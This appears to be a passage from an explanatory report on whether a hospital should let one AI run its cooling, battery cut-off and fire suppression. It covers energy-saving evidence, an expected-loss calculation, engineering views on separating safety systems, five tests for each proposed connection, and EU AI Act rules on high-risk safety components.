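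Even with good measurements, it may be unclear whether a system is worth buying. *Commercial building HVAC demand flexibility with model predictive control* (2025) concludes that it is still hard to tell whether the savings in a particular building would cover the cost of installation.

### Which gains need several domains?

All the energy savings in the table came from heating or cooling alone. Two other gains need information from elsewhere in the building.

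The first is shifting cooling to hours when electricity is cheap. The hospital could cool its wards a little more in the morning and let them warm up during the expensive afternoon. In the five-year office trial, the researchers estimated that predictive control would cut annual costs by 61% under experimental prices that changed over time. This figure can't be compared directly with the 45% energy saving to show how much the price information added, because it measures money rather than energy.

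Shifting cooling in this way requires the AI to read a price, but not to operate a breaker. Drawing power from the hospital's batteries during expensive hours would require control of the power system and would use up the reserve for the operating theatres.

The second gain comes from knowing where people are. An AI with badge records could stop cooling an empty floor before its temperature sensors showed any change. But the AI in Luo and colleagues' trials handled changing occupancy using measurements from the cooling plant, such as temperatures and water flow. None of these results shows how much badge records would add. If they helped, the hospital could send the AI a count of people on each floor, without names or any control over the doors.

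The evidence is weaker still for gains that require one AI to act on several domains. For example, an AI might prevent a fire by restarting a chiller during a power cut, but nobody has measured how often this would happen in real buildings.

### The hospital's decision in numbers

Suppose the AI saves the hospital $200,000 a year, which would be 10% of a $2 million cooling bill. Suppose also that an uncontrolled battery fire would cost $500 million, including damage, lost services and a value for deaths. Both figures are invented. The AI is worth having, on average, if it adds less than this many fires a year:

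200,000 / 500,000,000 = 0.0004

That is one extra fire every 2,500 years. When a fault in the AI disables every layer it runs in 1% of overheatings, the two designs give very different results:

- **The AI runs all three layers.** Fires rise by about 0.001 a year, so expected losses rise by about $500,000 a year. The hospital loses about $300,000 a year overall.
- **Fire suppression stays outside the AI.** Fires rise by about 0.00001 a year, so expected losses rise by about $5,000. The hospital gains about $195,000.

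The 1% is the least certain number in the calculation, so the hospital should vary it:

| Chance that the AI disables every layer it runs | Added yearly loss if it runs all three layers | Added yearly loss if suppression stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5,000 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $500 |
| 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| 10% | $5 million | $50,000 |
| 100% | $50 million | $500,000 |

If the AI runs all three layers, it is worth using only when its fault rate is below about 0.4%. To be 95% confident of that, the hospital would need about 750 test overheatings without a joint failure. If suppression stays outside the AI's control, the AI is worth using up to a fault rate of about 40%. The hospital can be fairly sure that its AI's fault rate is lower than that, even without precise tests.

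The energy saving is uncertain too. If it were a third of the estimate, as in Khabbazi and Kircher's example, the AI would save only about $67,000 a year. The highest acceptable fault rate would fall to about 0.13% if the AI controlled all three layers, and to about 13% if suppression were kept outside its control.

Putting suppression under the AI has no benefit here, because the $200,000 saving comes from running the chillers efficiently and the gas valve uses almost no energy. At a fault rate of 1%, the hospital would take on $495,000 a year in extra expected losses, so it could justify spending up to that amount each year to keep suppression independent.

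Moving the battery cut-off outside as well would be worth much less, about $4,500 a year, because the independent suppression already prevents most of the added fires. That might pay for a simple temperature switch, but not for a second control room.

If the AI's cooling decisions made overheating ten times as frequent, the added loss would be about $95,000 with suppression kept outside the joined system, or nearly half the saving. A thermostat that keeps the AI from overheating the room guards against that loss as well as harm to patients.

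### What the average leaves out

A certain loss of $500,000 a year has the same expected value as a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $500 million. A hospital could survive the first but perhaps not the second.

Suppose the hospital would go bankrupt after losing $100 million, and patients, insurers and the public would bear the rest. With all three layers under the AI, the hospital's own expected loss is then only $100,000 a year. The AI leaves the hospital $100,000 better off, but it still leaves everyone together, including the hospital, $300,000 worse off. A manager who looked only at the hospital's accounts would approve a design that harms other people more than it helps the hospital.

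The hospital would probably not discover the mistake from experience. With one fire expected every 1,000 years, it has a 97% chance of going 30 years without one. By then it would have saved $6 million, and its managers would reasonably regard the AI as a success. If many hospitals used the same model, some would probably have a fire, and a shared fault could cause several at once.

Deaths are also hard to include in an average. Suppose the $500 million consists of $300 million for the building and services, and $10 million for each of 20 deaths. At $30 million per death, the total would be $900 million. The expected loss would rise to $900,000 a year if the AI controls all three layers, and to $9,000 if suppression stays separate. The design with separate suppression is acceptable at either value, so the hospital can choose it without settling what a life is worth.

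But a total doesn't show whether the patients at risk have agreed to that risk. A patient in intensive care gets little from a lower electricity bill and can't easily leave in a fire. One solution is to set a maximum fire frequency first and compare savings only among the designs that meet it. If the maximum were one fire in 10,000 years, the hospital would have to reject an AI that ran all three layers at a 1% fault rate, even if it saved $2 million a year. With suppression outside the AI's control, the expected rate is one fire in 50,000 years, which leaves some room for error.

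### Separate, integrate or prove independence?

People who build and regulate control systems disagree about how far to join them. Their views fall roughly into three groups.

Supporters of physical separation argue that an engineer can check whether a cable exists, but can't check every way shared software might fail. At Browns Ferry, for example, a fire defeated isolation that had looked adequate on paper. They also argue that the expense of separation is predictable, while the harm from a missed connection becomes clear only after an accident. VA's fire alarm rule and McCrea-Steele's case against merging control and safety systems both reflect this view.

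Supporters of full integration reply that separation can also kill people. Firefighters may search empty rooms, and hazards that cross departments may go unnoticed. Separate systems also waste energy every day, while the accidents that separation prevents are rare. On this view, much of today's separation reflects the limits of older equipment, and better software can manage the risks. Bushby's case for connecting fire alarms comes closest to this position, although he still wanted filters to protect the alarms.

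A third group would allow integration wherever engineers can show that the safety system still works after everything it shares with other systems has failed. They would not accept separate cabinets as sufficient if both use the same breaker, but they would allow a shared screen if the safety system can work without it. General Design Criterion 24 for nuclear plants takes this approach. DeepMind's design is partly similar because the data centre's own control system kept its limits outside the AI, but the company did not publish evidence that the control system and the AI could not fail together.

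These groups agree that people should often be able to see data from several systems together. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can prove that complex software is independent, and about who should have to prove it. Supporters of separation want the integrator to prove that the connection is safe, while supporters of integration ask why a hospital should give up a measurable benefit because of a fault nobody has found.

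They also disagree about whether accidents that spread through connections are more common than those that better coordination would have prevented. Nobody has good accident rates for comparable joined and separate buildings, but the battery room example shows how reliable a coordinating AI would have to be. Suppose the AI prevented half of all overheatings by noticing problems early. If it also ran all three layers, it would need a fault rate of about 0.01% or lower to avoid increasing fires. If suppression stayed separate, fires would stay at about their original frequency even with a fault rate of 1%.

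The example supports requiring proof of independence for the strongest safety layer and allowing more flexibility in the rest. It doesn't refute the general case for integration, because it leaves out the lives that better coordination might save in other emergencies.

### Five tests for a proposed connection

The hospital can apply these questions to each connection separately, instead of deciding once whether to integrate the whole building.

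1. **Does safety need the connection?** The fire alarm has to stop the fans, so it needs a connection to them. A relay can provide it without an AI.
2. **Is reading enough?** An AI that can see electricity prices can cool the wards early without controlling the power supply.
3. **Can staff reverse the action before it does harm?** If a ward is 1°C too warm, they usually have hours to correct it. If the AI holds back the suppression gas during a fire, they may have only seconds.
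4. **Does a strong layer stay outside?** That layer must work when everything the AI can reach has failed.
5. **Who bears the loss?** If it would fall mainly on patients or neighbours, the hospital's savings are not enough to justify the connection.

If staff can't reverse an action in time and there is no strong layer of protection outside the AI, the action should fail the tests, however much it would save. The table applies the tests to four proposals.

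| Test | Smoke control | Energy optimisation | Unlocking doors | Hiding false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does safety need it? | Yes | No | Only for escape | No |
| Is reading enough? | No | Yes, outside the cooling system | Usually | Yes |
| Can staff reverse it in time? | Often not | Usually | Sometimes | Often not |
| Is a strong layer outside? | Only if the fire panel is independent | Yes, with a thermostat and suppression | For escape, but not for theft | Not if staff see only the AI's list |
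| Who bears the loss? | Patients and staff | Mostly the hospital | Patients and staff | Patients and staff |
| Decision | Connect with fixed rules | Allow the AI within limits | Fixed release, human approval | Let the AI sort, not hide |

Smoke control needs a connection between the fire and HVAC systems, but the response should follow rules that engineers have tested in advance. The AI can still help by reading monthly test records and pointing out a damper that closes more slowly each time.

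Joining control systems is easiest to justify for energy optimisation. The AI reads prices, the number of people on each floor and the weather, and changes only ward temperatures. The hospital still needs the thermostat and a reserved supply of chilled water for the battery room. Without them, an ordinary mistake in the wards, which would otherwise mostly cost the hospital money, could cause a battery fire.

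Door locks need an automatic release that works without the AI, so that people can escape a fire. Connecting the AI to the locks so that it can open the basement for a contractor is only a convenience, and locking the door again doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. The AI can prepare the request and attach the work order, but a guard should approve it. The hospital might make an exception for the lobby doors, since they are open to the public during the day.

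Hiding alarms is the most tempting of the four, because false alarms take up so much staff time. The AI can provide most of the same benefit by listing the alarms most likely to be real first and leaving the others visible. Fire alarms and battery temperature warnings should reach staff directly, so that somebody can still see one if the AI ranks it too low.

### Who decides in law?

The owner usually decides whether to join the systems, within limits set by building codes and local officials. The European Union's AI Act adds rules for the AI itself. It allows uses it classes as high-risk but requires companies to assess the risks and provide for human oversight. These uses include AI as a safety component in critical infrastructure, which covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

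Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI that controls the fire alarm in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but only if an EU country has formally identified the centre's operator as critical. An AI that predicts the load on the centre's network is not high-risk.

The listed category does not include hospitals, and "heating" means district heating and cooling networks, not a building's own boilers. The example hospital could therefore put its alarm, cut-off and suppression under one AI without falling into this category, though other laws on fire safety or products might still prevent it.

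Under the draft, adding a person to approve the AI's decisions does not by itself remove the high-risk label. Splitting one AI into several agents does not remove it either, if the agents together serve a high-risk purpose. Both points would also affect designs like the hospital's.

In its draft, the European Commission also tells assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This resembles the test of whether a strong layer stays outside the AI, and gives companies a reason to keep one. But the draft doesn't specify how reliable or independent the backup must be.

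Two months after the draft appeared, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure endangers people or property. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as improving performance, doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

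That exception matters because a company decides what its product is for, and might describe a cooling AI as only an energy saver. Suppose such an AI runs the cooling for a data centre's backup batteries. If its failure could start a fire, it is a safety component however the company describes it. But if an independent thermostat would prevent the fire, the company could argue that the AI is not a safety component. The draft guidelines predate the new definition, so the final version will have to explain how the exception applies to such cases.

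The amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), also postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products as a safety component.

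The exclusion for performance optimisation also takes effect on 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. If so, operators of critical infrastructure will have to follow the high-risk rules for eight months before they can rely on the exclusion.
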